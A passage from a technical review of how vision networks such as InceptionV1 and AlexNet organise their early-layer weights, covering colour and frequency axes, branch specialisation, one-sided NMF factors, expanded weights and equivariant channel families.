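The first layer's colour-contrast detectors tend to respond to low spatial frequencies and many of its Gabor filters to higher ones, so colour and frequency are correlated across the channels. For example, if 15 of 20 black-and-white filters and 2 of 20 colour filters had high frequency, the correlation between being black-and-white and having high frequency would be 0.66.

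SVD always produces perpendicular axes, so the right angle between the two axes in the plots is not evidence that colour and frequency are independent. If the two properties are correlated, the leading colour axis probably also captures much of the difference in frequency. The second axis then shows only the differences in partners that the first doesn't account for.

The frequency axis could also reflect a difference among the black-and-white filters alone. Suppose the channels form three groups: fine black-and-white filters, coarse black-and-white filters, and colour filters. The first axis could separate colour from the rest, and the second could separate the two black-and-white groups. The second would then look like a frequency axis, although frequency would make no difference among the colour filters. One could test for this by checking whether the second axis sorts filters by frequency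 within the colour group and within the black-and-white group. In a related test, Voss, Goh and colleagues trained a small four-branch model, which seems to support their prediction that a layer with more than two branches would also specialise by frequency.

### Why might the division arise?

One explanation is that colour in photographs varies more smoothly than brightness. A leaf or a wall has much the same hue all over, while shadows and texture change its brightness from one pixel to the next. A network that adapts to such images would need fine filters for brightness but only coarse ones for colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain their three directions this way, noting that the directions match the known covariance of colours in natural images.

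The statistics of images seem to be enough to produce the two families of filter, since networks trained without labels develop them too. In *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019), the filters learned by a local rule are selective for either orientation or colour. *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction* (2022) describes a network whose first convolution turns red, green and blue into something like a brightness channel and opponent colour channels. Its second convolution develops oriented filters and local averages.

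They don't explain why the next layer keeps the families apart, since a second-layer channel could just as well combine a Gabor filter with a colour detector. The second explanation is that later features need the two kinds of information for different purposes. For example, a feature that locates a contour exactly needs fine brightness filters, while one that decides whether a region is orange needs colour detectors, and neither gains much from the other kind of input. If most later features are like this, training is unlikely to build strong connections between the two families.

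Some of the control experiments by Harris and colleagues suggest that colour opponency depends partly on how useful colour is for the task. When they randomly swapped the red, green and blue channels of each training image, the vast majority of colour-opponent channels disappeared, while spatial opponency remained. The images still contained colour differences, but particular colours were no longer associated with particular classes. Networks trained to read house numbers from street photographs, where colour hardly helps, also had less colour opponency than those trained on CIFAR-10. Untrained networks with random weights had none.

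These controls concern channel responses, and no published experiment has tested either explanation on the weights between the layers. A first test could take the public networks from Harris and colleagues that have a 32-channel second layer, build |W| for the first two layers, and compare networks trained on normal images with those trained on swapped colours. If usefulness shapes the connections, the colour axis should be weak or absent in the networks trained on swapped colours.

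### Do early weights recur in other networks?

Brice Ménard, who had urged Voss, Goh and colleagues to look for larger-scale structure, later took up the wider question of whether different networks develop the same connections in their early layers. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers.

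They first looked at the spatial structure of the kernels, treating each kernel slice as a small grid of numbers and computing the main patterns of variation across all the slices in a layer. From the second layer on, nearly the same few patterns appeared at every depth, for three kernel sizes and three datasets, and even in a network trained on random labels. Neighbouring patterns of similar strength sometimes swapped ranks, and the same instability could affect the "frequency" axis.

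Guth and Ménard then built networks in which these spatial patterns are fixed and training adjusts only how channels are mixed. The channels of a layer have no common order across networks, so they had to align two networks before comparing them. They showed both networks the same images and found the rotation A that best maps a layer's activity φ(x) in the first network to its activity φ′(x) in the second, so that φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x) for an image x. A next-layer channel with weights w in the first network then corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second. They compared the main directions of the aligned weights on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected from a random rotation and 1 is about as high as the limited number of channels allows.

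Networks that differed only in their random initialization had very similar directions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet with no classes in common also had very similar directions over a range of layers, though the similarity decreased towards the output. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), an earlier study from the same line of work, also found that networks with different random initializations share the informative part of their weights after alignment. These results make it more plausible that the agreement between the ImageNet and Places365 copies of InceptionV1 is not a coincidence.

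Guth and Ménard found that channel mixing in a network trained on true ImageNet labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to that in a network trained on random labels. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were much more similar to each other. All the networks were trained on the same images, so image statistics alone can't determine how early layers combine their channels. The task has a large influence, which fits the explanation from later use.

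Guth and Ménard do not interpret the shared directions one by one, so we don't know whether any of them corresponds to colour or frequency. They also keep the signs of the weights and allow rotations, which change |W|. For example, if two input channels each feed only their own output channel with a weight of 1, the groups are perfectly separate. Rotating the input side by 45 degrees leaves the singular values of W the same, but every entry of |W| becomes 0.71 and the groups vanish. Real networks are less free to rotate because the ReLU acts on each channel separately, and Gabor filters do appear as individual channels in many networks. Still, two networks could share all their main directions and differ in the groups that |W| shows.

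### A parallel in the visual cortex

Voss, Goh and colleagues mention a similar division in V2, the second area of the primate visual cortex, where some stripes of tissue are sensitive to orientation or brightness and others contain colour-selective neurons. They credit Patrick Mineault with the comparison and are unsure how useful it is. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes were struck that specialisation emerges without any branch-specific rules, since many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They add that it seems to emerge even without predetermined branches, but only the SVD plots support this second point. The parallel is also less close in V1, the first visual area. Harris and colleagues cite recordings from macaques in which most colour-responsive cells in V1 are also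 selective for orientation.

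## Do networks that are split into branches form the same groups?

The colour axis in the weights of InceptionV1 has an older counterpart in AlexNet, the network behind the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet was too large for one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split it across two (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Each processor held half of the 96 kernels in the first layer and half of the 256 in the second. The second-layer kernels took input only from first-layer kernels on the same processor, so each half of the first two layers formed a branch. The third layer took input from both branches.

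After training, the first-layer kernels on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this split in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, although which processor had the colour-specific kernels could vary. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss, Goh and colleagues, describes the two groups as black-and-white Gabor filters and low-frequency colour detectors, and uses feature visualisation to show that the split continues in the second layer. Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found colour and brightness information segregated in AlexNet's early layers in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018).

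AlexNet's design removes half of the 24,576 possible pairings between first-layer and second-layer channels, which guarantees two unconnected groups but does not determine which kernels end up together. If 48 of the 96 first-layer kernels were colour detectors and kernels were assigned to the halves at random, each half would get about 24 colour detectors, and rarely more than 30.

Voss, Goh and colleagues report that the same division appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained. It also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and in such models trained on Places instead of ImageNet. They don't report the number of runs or a measure of how cleanly the kernels separate.

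The split also persists when the branches are longer. In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, a modified AlexNet keeps its two streams separate through all five convolutional layers. The filters in one stream are selective for orientation but not colour and prefer higher spatial frequencies, while those in the other are selective for colour and prefer lower frequencies. The colour stream helps classify images of animate things, and the other stream helps classify images of both animate and inanimate things.

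### The feedback loop and the hidden division

Voss, Goh and colleagues suspect a feedback loop during training. One branch may start, by chance, with slightly more colour-sensitive kernels in its first layer. Its second-layer kernels can then build colour features more easily than edge features, so training pushes them towards colour. This makes colour kernels in the branch's first layer more useful, so training produces more of them. The other branch drifts towards edges in the same way. In an ordinary layer, a feature's position isn't under this pressure, because every channel connects to every channel of the next layer.

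The loop explains why the branches come to differ, but not why they always differ by colour. A chance imbalance between vertical and horizontal edges could grow in the same way. Networks may already divide features by colour without branches, in which case branching would only make that division visible. Voss, Goh and colleagues looked for such a division between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches.

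AlexNet's branches and the SVD both separate colour features from edge features, but the branches are weak evidence of how strongly an ordinary network separates them. Branching removes half of AlexNet's connections, and training will tend to arrange the features so that the missing connections are the least useful ones. If colour and edge features exchange somewhat less information than other pairs of groups, splitting them does the least harm, even if an unbranched network would have strong connections between them.

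### Four branches instead of two

To test the prediction about frequency that they had drawn from the second SVD axis, Voss, Goh and colleagues built a small ImageNet model with four branches in its first layer and roughly the InceptionV1 architecture after that. Its branches held

- high-frequency black-and-white filters
- mid-frequency filters, mostly black-and-white
- mid-frequency colour filters
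- low-frequency colour filters.

They conclude only that the prediction "seems like it may be true". The result also suggests that the frequency axis doesn't merely repeat the colour axis, because the extra branches divide the colour filters into a mid-frequency and a low-frequency branch. Colour and frequency are still correlated, since no branch holds high-frequency colour or low-frequency black-and-white filters.

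This evidence comes from one model, and the labels describe what its filters look like. Scoring each filter's colour and frequency, and comparing the scores over several training runs, would make the test much stronger. It would also help to know how far the four branches extend. If they rejoined immediately after the first layer's kernels, swapping two kernels between otherwise identical branches would make no difference to the network, so the feedback loop could not sort the filters into groups.

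### What gradient descent does with parallel branches

In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) study why branches diverge when nothing in the design distinguishes them. Their networks consist of M branches with the same architecture and different random starting weights. The output is the sum of the branch outputs, f(x) = v₁(x) + ... + v_M(x). Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error L. For the weights θₖ of branch k, that direction depends on

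∂L/∂θₖ = (∂vₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ · (∂L/∂f).

The first factor measures how the output of branch k responds to its own weights. The second is the error signal of the whole network, which all branches share. Once one branch handles an example well, the shared error for that example is close to zero, so the other branches stop learning from it. A branch that barely responds to an example also learns little from it, because its first factor is small.

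Brokman and Gilboa first tested networks whose branches were single neurons, using four training points. They trained networks with 2 to 30 branches, 1,000 times at each size. The success rate rose with the number of branches and reached about 100% at ten. In a similar toy problem, adding more branches hardly changed how many contributed anything.

When 16 small image classifiers were trained as branches of one network on CIFAR-10, some branches specialized in certain classes and others contributed almost nothing. Two branches shared the horses, deer and birds, with one most confident about close-ups of heads and the other about whole bodies. In an image generator with nine branches, the branches trained on faces produced separate components for highlights, diffuse light, hue and texture.

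To check whether the branches learn independently, Brokman and Gilboa computed the Hessian, a table of how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. For the first-layer weights of the 16 branches, the table was almost block-diagonal, meaning that changing a weight in one branch had little effect on the gradients in the others. They conjecture that this is because most weights of a branch have no influence on its output for most examples. Their argument depends on assumptions that they call sensible but do not prove, such as that a trained network fits few examples perfectly.

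Their branches run in parallel all the way to the output, whereas AlexNet's first pair joins after two layers. The mechanism also isn't specific to colour. It explains why two branches don't do the same work, but not how they divide it.

A more exact account exists for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear step and so are easier to analyse. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, treat each feature as one pattern in the relation between inputs and outputs. Parallel pathways compete to represent it, and their contributions must add up to its full strength. Let p_a and p_b be the strength of the feature in each layer of pathways a and b, and let D be the number of weight matrices in each pathway. Once the strengths are large, they grow at rates in the ratio

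dp_a/dp_b ≈ (p_a/p_b)^(D−1).

Suppose pathway a is ahead by 10%. With D = 2, it grows 1.1 times as fast, which only preserves its relative lead. With D = 8, it grows about 1.9 times as fast (1.1⁷), and its lead widens until it carries nearly the whole feature. In the simulations of Shi and colleagues, deeper pathways did end in more one-sided solutions, and the main result also held in networks with nonlinear steps. AlexNet's first pair of branches has D = 3 if we count the weights into the layer where they join, so the theory predicts only moderate competition there.

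In this theory, the branches compete for each feature separately, and small random differences at the start decide the outcome. With two branches, ten colour features would therefore all land in the same one only about once in 512 trials. The theory can explain why one feature settles in one branch, but not why the colour features settle together. That would require related features to make each other more likely to settle in the same branch, for example by using the same first-layer detectors, as the feedback-loop explanation assumes.

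Specialisation may also depend on the size of the training steps, which Shi and colleagues' result assumes are very small. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that putting a whole feature in one pathway gives a sharp solution, where the error rises steeply if the weights move slightly. Dividing the feature evenly among H pathways with L layers each multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1). In one of their examples, with two pathways of 20 layers and a feature of strength 1, the sharpness is 20 when one pathway holds the feature and about 10.7 when they share it equally.

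Training cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. Here, a step size of 0.15 sets the limit at about 13.3, which rules out the one-sided solution but permits the shared one. The feature first concentrates in one pathway, as with small steps. The weights then oscillate, which moves part of the feature to the other pathway. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two pathways. A branched network therefore does not always specialise, though AlexNet shows that specialisation can persist under ordinary training. Krizhevsky and colleagues began with a step size of 0.01 and divided it by ten three times, but nobody has worked out which side of the limit this puts AlexNet on.

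### Later layers of InceptionV1

AlexNet is split again in its later layers, but the pattern there is much less clear. Voss, Goh and colleagues describe something like dozens of small clusters, each assigned to a branch, but say they may be seeing patterns in noise. They find clearer cases in branches that make up a small part of their layer and can specialise in a narrow set of features.

Their best examples are the 5×5 branches of InceptionV1. In mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the layer's 256 channels and contains all 9 of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. In mixed3b, it has 96 of 480 channels and contains all 30 curve-related features, which include circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves. The branch in mixed4a seems to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but there is no complete list of that layer's features to count them against.

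Voss, Goh and colleagues give the probability of the mixed3a result arising by chance as less than 1 in 10⁸. The calculation assumes that the 9 detectors land on random channels. The first has a chance of 32/256 of landing in the branch. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in the branch, so the second has a chance of 31/255, and so on:

(32/256) × (31/255) × ... × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

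For mixed3b, the product has 30 factors, from 96/480 down to 67/451, and comes to about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. The published bound is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

These numbers are less precise than they look, because people defined the categories by hand and the researchers chose the branches after looking at them. Olah first noticed branch specialisation while browsing channels in a visualisation tool, so a fair test has to count the other striking patterns he could have found. InceptionV1 has nine blocks of four branches. If each block had 30 feature families, there would be 1,080 combinations of branch and family. Multiplying the mixed3a probability by 1,080 still gives less than 3 in a million.

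Uncertain category boundaries matter more, but random placement is still a poor explanation in both layers. Suppose the list for mixed3a had wrongly left out four detectors in other branches, so that only 9 of 13 were in the 5×5 branch. The probability of at least 9 being there by chance would still be only a few in a million. With five missing curve features in mixed3b, the probability would remain below 1 in 10¹⁵.

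Kernel size is a more serious alternative explanation. The 5×5 branches cover a wider area than the 3×3 and 1×1 branches, and a curve detector may need that area. Voss, Goh and colleagues raise this objection and reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, operate at the same scale and have fairly similar features. They ask why, if only kernel size mattered, the 5×5 branch has no curves in mixed3a and no colour in mixed3b.

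The reply shows that a 5×5 kernel does not by itself determine what a branch detects, but kernel size may still matter. Curves in mixed3b may be larger or more complex than those in mixed3a and so benefit more from a wide kernel. AlexNet is better evidence on this point because its two halves have kernels of equal size. To test this in the later layers, one could train an InceptionV1 whose branches all have the same kernel size and see whether the curves still gather in one branch.

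The narrow input to the 5×5 branches also fits the feedback loop. Each branch begins with a 1×1 layer that reduces its input to a few channels, 16 in mixed3a and 32 in mixed3b, which all its 5×5 kernels must share. Curves, circles and spirals can use many of the same input features, so placing them in the same branch makes good use of these few channels.

Voss, Goh and colleagues also regard residual networks as branched, because each block adds its output to a running sum, so successive blocks act partly in parallel. They typically see specialised blocks in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, perhaps because the exact order of the blocks matters less there, but they publish no counts.

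### Looking for features across branches

The counts in mixed3a and mixed3b treat each channel as one feature. Sparse autoencoders can instead find features that several channels represent together, and such a feature may span more than one branch.

Gorton first trained separate autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. Later experiments on all of mixed3b contradicted this. Gorton measured the share of each learned feature's positive weight that lay on channels of the 5×5 branch. It was about 80% for the most concentrated feature and nearly zero for others, and many features seemed to spread over several branches. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the most concentrated features, which supports the earlier finding. But the features themselves are less sharply divided between branches than one would expect from all 30 curve-related channels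 lying in one branch. In preliminary work on mixed5b, near the end of the network, only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

Bozoukov looked at the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e. He trained one autoencoder on each whole layer, with 16 learned features per channel. He allowed only the 32 strongest features to be active at a time, to reduce the number of features that never activate, a common problem with older autoencoders. He trained on activations from the ten positions with the strongest overall activity in each ImageNet picture, about a billion sets of activations per layer. He measured how much of each feature lay in a given branch, and interpreted the features using visualisations and images that activate them.

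The 5×5 branch of mixed4a again seemed to hold features for complex shapes. In mixed4b, it held features for animals in particular positions or facing a particular way, and in mixed4c it held a mixture of these and more general animal features. In mixed4d and mixed4e, the features looked specific to animal parts or species. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in the 1×1 branch.

Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The channels that contribute most to these features are in the 5×5 branch of each layer. He takes this as a sign that branches of the same kernel size specialise in similar things from layer to layer, although the next layer receives the outputs of all branches. His other evidence is that two-dimensional maps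 of the learned features in mixed4b and mixed4c look alike.

This evidence is much weaker than the counts for mixed3a and mixed3b. Bozoukov selected examples to show a trend and did not classify all the features in a branch. ImageNet has many dog categories, so animal features may be common in every branch. Showing that a branch specialises in them would require comparing how often they occur in different branches.

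The threshold for calling a feature specialised is also unclear. He calls the animal-face feature in mixed4c specialised because about 40% of its norm is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, or 12.5%. If the 40% is a share of the squared weights, it is more than three times the share for a feature spread evenly across the channels. If it is a ratio of L2 norms, an evenly spread feature would score √0.125, or about 35%, so 40% is barely higher. The same question applies to the animal-part features in mixed4d, which score between 0.4 and 0.6. Shuffling each feature's weights across the channels would give the right baseline for either measure.

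## What do the weights reveal in the next few layers?

Voss, Goh and colleagues applied their SVD only to the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1. In most work on the weights of the next three (conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b), researchers start with a few channels that seem to detect variants of the same thing, then test whether a small number of input patterns can account for all the channels' weights. This approach keeps each weight's sign and position, which |W| discards.

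### Splitting the weights into additive parts

The main tool is one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Ordinary NMF approximates a table without negative numbers by a sum of a few parts that have no negative numbers either. Weights can be negative, so Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, apply this restriction only to the input channels. For a chosen set of output channels j, the approximation is

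W[u, v, i, j] ≈ Σₖ S[u, v, j, k] · C[i, k], with every C[i, k] ≥ 0.

Each k is a factor, and C[i, k] is the amount of input channel i in it. The spatial part, S[u, v, j, k], gives the strength and sign of factor k's connection to output channel j at offset (u, v). The chosen output channels share the same factors and differ only in how those factors are arranged in space. The researcher chooses the number of factors in advance.

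Suppose detector A responds to fine texture on the left and smooth shading on the right, and detector B responds to the mirror image. Each has weights from four input channels at two positions.

| Detector and position | Fine 1 | Fine 2 | Smooth 1 | Smooth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A, right | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, left | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, right | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

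All four rows are the same apart from the sign, so an SVD of this table needs only one pattern, proportional to (2, 1, −1, −1), with fine texture at one end and smooth shading at the other. One-sided NMF can't use that pattern because it doesn't allow negative entries for input channels. One way to compute a one-sided NMF is to put the positive and negative weights in separate rows, run ordinary NMF, and subtract the negative part afterwards. With two factors, this gives (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Detector A uses the fine factor with +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the smooth factor with −1 on the left and +1 on the right. An NMF factor is thus a set of channels whose weights have the same sign, while an SVD axis can be a contrast between two sets.

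In this example, using |W| would hide the distinction between fine and smooth channels. "Fine 2" and the two smooth channels have weights of size 1 everywhere, so their unsigned profiles are identical and an SVD would put them at the same point. In a full layer, an SVD of |W| could separate fine channels from smooth ones only if other output channels had larger absolute weights for one kind than the other.

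The example also shows that NMF with two factors will split any single contrast into its two sides, so finding two factors is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if each factor has a consistent meaning and the same two factors explain many detectors.

### High-low frequency detectors

Schubert and colleagues studied 15 channels of mixed3a that respond to high spatial frequency on one side and low spatial frequency on the other. In photographs, these channels often respond to a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also respond where there is no object edge, for example to the text of a watermark. To check this description, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a different frequency on each side, then varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the frequencies. Each channel preferred a limited range of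 angles, and together the channels covered the full circle.

The weights suggest that the network builds such detectors by placing unoriented texture detectors side by side, rather than from earlier channels that already have an orientation. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to channel 110 of mixed3a either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors have the same pattern at different angles, and their input channels fall into the same two clusters.

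Schubert and colleagues then applied one-sided NMF to the weights of six of these detectors, tracing them back to conv2d2 and, separately, to conv2d1. Both times, they found a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. The table lists the five largest channel contributions to each factor.

| Earlier layer | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
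| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

These numbers can be compared safely only within a factor, because doubling a factor's channel entries and halving its spatial entries leaves the product unchanged. They therefore don't show that high frequency counts twice as much as low frequency. In conv2d2, the largest contribution to the high-frequency factor is about 1.7 times the fifth largest, compared with 1.3 times for the low-frequency factor, so the low-frequency factor draws more evenly on its leading channels.

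The two factors have nearly opposite spatial parts, with the low-frequency factor exciting a detector where the high-frequency factor inhibits it. This is close to the worked example, so the split into two factors was expected. Better evidence comes from a separate test with single-frequency textures, which Schubert and colleagues made from cosine waves at right angles to one another and rotated to many angles. The angle had little effect on either factor's response, though rotating a crossed texture like this changes it less than rotating stripes would. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, so each has a consistent meaning.

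The network's design may have made the factors look cleaner. A 1×1 bottleneck comes before the 3×3 kernels, as it does in the 5×5 branches, and Schubert and colleagues point out that multiplying the two sets of weights resembles the factorisation itself. But the bottleneck cannot be the whole explanation. Szegedy and colleagues gave it 96 channels, while six detectors with nine positions each have only 54 rows of weights, so it does not force those rows into a few patterns. Schubert and colleagues also found similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a 50-layer residual network, some of which lack such a bottleneck.

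Not every input fits the two factors neatly. The weights from channel 181 of conv2d2 to channel 70 of mixed3a mostly follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor. Since channel 181 already detects a contrast between two textures, one might expect it to excite channel 70 in a solid stripe down the middle instead. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so it doesn't respond only to frequency. Schubert and colleagues do not report how much of the weights the two factors leave unexplained.

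### Detecting the absence of colour

In mixed3a, some channels distinguish colour from its absence, rather than one hue from another. Colour features inhibit the simplest of these channels, the black-and-white detector.

If all of a channel's weights are negative, it needs a positive bias to become active, because its inputs come from a ReLU and are never negative. Suppose the bias is 1 and each of two colour channels has a weight of −2. In a grey patch, both inputs are 0, so the sum is 1 and the detector responds. If either colour input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1, the ReLU outputs 0, and the detector stops responding.

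Other channels in mixed3a respond to black and white on one side and colour on the other. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains most of these channels' weights with a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor. The arrangement is the same as in high-low frequency detectors, with colour in place of frequency.

The colour factor shows that several colour features of conv2d2 feed these detectors in similar ways. This is some evidence that the division between colour and black-and-white in the first two layers continues deeper into the network. But the researchers chose these detectors for comparing colour with its absence, so the detectors' weights can't show how strong the division is across the whole layer.

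### Relating layers that are not adjacent

Channel 208 of mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are detectors that compare black and white with colour, but those five connections do not directly show what the channel looks for in conv2d2. *Visualizing Weights* answers this with expanded weights, which multiply the weights of successive layers and ignore the nonlinear steps between them. For two 1×1 layers, the expanded weight from channel i to channel k is

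E[i, k] = Σⱼ W₁[i, j] · W₂[j, k],

where j runs over the channels in between. For larger kernels, the calculation also adds up the offsets, so two 3×3 layers give a 5×5 grid of expanded weights. In practice, researchers usually obtain these numbers by computing the gradient of the later channel with respect to the earlier one, after removing each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

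For channel 208, the expanded weights show that the five detectors together detect an absence of colour at the centre. The method also helps with bottlenecks, whose few channels often mix unrelated features. Skipping the bottlenecks relates the detectors in mixed3a directly to the more readable channels of conv2d2. Weights expanded over several layers typically have smooth spatial shapes, which *Visualizing Weights* compares to electron orbitals, but it isn't clear how to interpret them.

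Schubert and colleagues admit that removing the nonlinear steps does not approximate the model's behavior well. They read an expanded weight as the influence an early channel would have if the channels in between were active. Whether those channels are active can change the result completely.

Channel 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors excite it whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Boundary detection seems to be the main use of these detectors. Of the 20 mixed3b channels with the largest L2 norm of weights from them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind.

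Suppose a fine-texture channel has the value L on the left of a boundary and R on the right. One high-low frequency detector computes max(L − R, 0) and its opposite computes max(R − L, 0). If the boundary detector adds the two with equal weight, its input from them is

max(L − R, 0) + max(R − L, 0) = |L − R|.

A boundary detector can add ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), where L and R are the amounts of a texture on the left and right. The sum is large whenever the texture differs between the two sides. Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, so the sum becomes (L − R) + (R − L) = 0 for every image. The expanded weights from the texture channel to the boundary detector are therefore zero on both sides, even though the texture strongly affects the detector. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of channel 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors but, according to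 the expanded weights, has almost no influence on channel 345.

The complex Gabor detectors of conv2d1 have the same problem. They add up Gabor filters of opposite sign, so expanding their weights back to the pixels would cancel much of what they detect. Expanded weights work well when the paths between two channels agree in sign, as they seem to for the centre of channel 208, but a value near zero does not show that the channels are unrelated.

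Multiplying the absolute weights instead would prevent the cancellation, since each side of the boundary would then get an expanded weight of 1 + 1 = 2, but it would also count paths that do cancel in the working network. *Visualizing Weights* suggests computing the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two channels, or looking at the gradient for a particular image. One could also factorise the gradients from many images to find the main cases. The methods that use particular images lose the advantage of needing only the weights.

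### Weights that follow orientation and hue

In several families, related channels have weights that differ in an orderly way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call this equivariance. In the standard definition, a function f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where g is a transformation such as a rotation. For ten curve detectors at different angles, rotating the image by one step should have the same effect as moving each response to the next detector in the series. If T moves each channel to its rotated counterpart, the weights follow a matching rule:

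W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The connection between two channels then depends only on their relative orientation. For kernels larger than 1×1, the spatial pattern of the weights must also rotate with the features. In the curve circuit, each detector in the later layer has positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation, and these weights trace the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector. Olah and colleagues note in *Zoom In* that when the earlier and later detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the curves align better.

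Channels that detect one colour at the centre and the opposing colour around it follow a similar rule for hue. A channel in the later layer has a positive weight from the earlier channel of the same hue and tends to have negative weights from channels of slightly different hue. The weights from very different hues are close to zero, though in earlier layers those weights are also negative. Some circuits depend on one property but not another. For example, a line detector responds more strongly if the colours differ on the two sides of the line, whatever the colours are. A change of colour along the line inhibits it.

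This makes it harder to find families with an SVD, because channels in the same family can have quite different connection profiles. Suppose each layer has one channel for each of six evenly spaced hues, and each channel in the later layer has a weight of 1 from its own hue, −0.5 from the two neighbouring hues and 0 from the rest. The singular values of |W| are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Every hue has the same entry in the leading singular vector, and the next two vectors together place the hues at the corners of a regular hexagon.

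An orderly family can therefore look like a ring instead of a tight cluster. The ring may still be separate from the rest of the layer if its members connect mainly to one another. But it has no clear place to divide it, and a method that assigns every channel to a group could put red and green in different families, although the hand-made sorting puts them in the same one.

The evidence for these regularities comes partly from selected examples. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues chose hue and curve detectors with simple, clean weights to make the patterns easier to see. They warn that families are often inexact and that finding them takes a lot of manual work.

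They also tested their account by training a model loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half its channels to have 16 rotated copies and made the other half insensitive to rotation, expecting the rotated channels to match the families in the ordinary network. In mixed3b, they found counterparts of the ordinary network's curve, boundary and oriented-fur detectors, among others. The result supports the idea that these families are more than a convenient way of sorting channels. However, they judged the matches by looking at the features, and the untuned model's test accuracy was "abysmal".

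*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the pattern. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, some choice of weights computes the same function and makes every layer equivariant. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights in an appropriate sense, which mathematicians have proved for a large class of networks but only conjecture for others.

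The theorem doesn't directly explain the curve detectors in an ImageNet classifier, because photographs have a normal way up and the classifier is therefore at best approximately symmetric under rotation. The theorem fits mirror images better, since most objects look equally natural when flipped from left to right. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found that rotated copies of features become less common in the middle layers, while horizontally flipped pairs become quite common.

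### Small weights and the limits of factors

All these circuits rely mainly on the largest weights. But the many small weights may matter more than their individual sizes suggest. Suppose a channel has 10 weights of size 1 and 182 of size 0.1. The small weights make up 15% of the sum of squares but 65% of the sum of absolute values. If the corresponding inputs were equally active and pushed in the same direction, the small weights would together have more effect than the large ones. If they pushed in random directions, most of their effects would cancel.

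*Visualizing Weights* suggests that the tail of small weights may be important because some neurons are polysemantic. For example, a neuron that mainly detects dogs may also carry a weak car feature through small weights. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, however, argues that many non-zero weights between features are essentially noise from overlapping features.

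The large-scale pattern in the weights seems to explain much of how curve detectors behave. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an artificial network whose weights researchers set by hand, using the main ideas they had learned from InceptionV1's weights. Its responses to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations approximate those of InceptionV1's curve detectors. This suggests that InceptionV1 does not need the unexplained small weights to detect simple curves, though they could still affect its responses to photographs.

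Factors reduce the number of weights to examine, but *Visualizing Weights* raises three objections to them. One is that a factor can be polysemantic. If we apply basic NMF to a boundary detector, a single factor contains high-low frequency detectors of both directions, because both excite the boundary detector in the same places. The factor hides the distinction between the two directions, which matters for understanding how the boundary detector works.

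One also can't treat a factor like a neuron when tracing its inputs further back, because a ReLU acts on each channel separately before the channels combine into a factor. For example, if two channels have sums of 3 and −3 before the ReLUs, a factor that adds the channels equally has the value 3. Adding the sums first and then applying a single ReLU would give 0.

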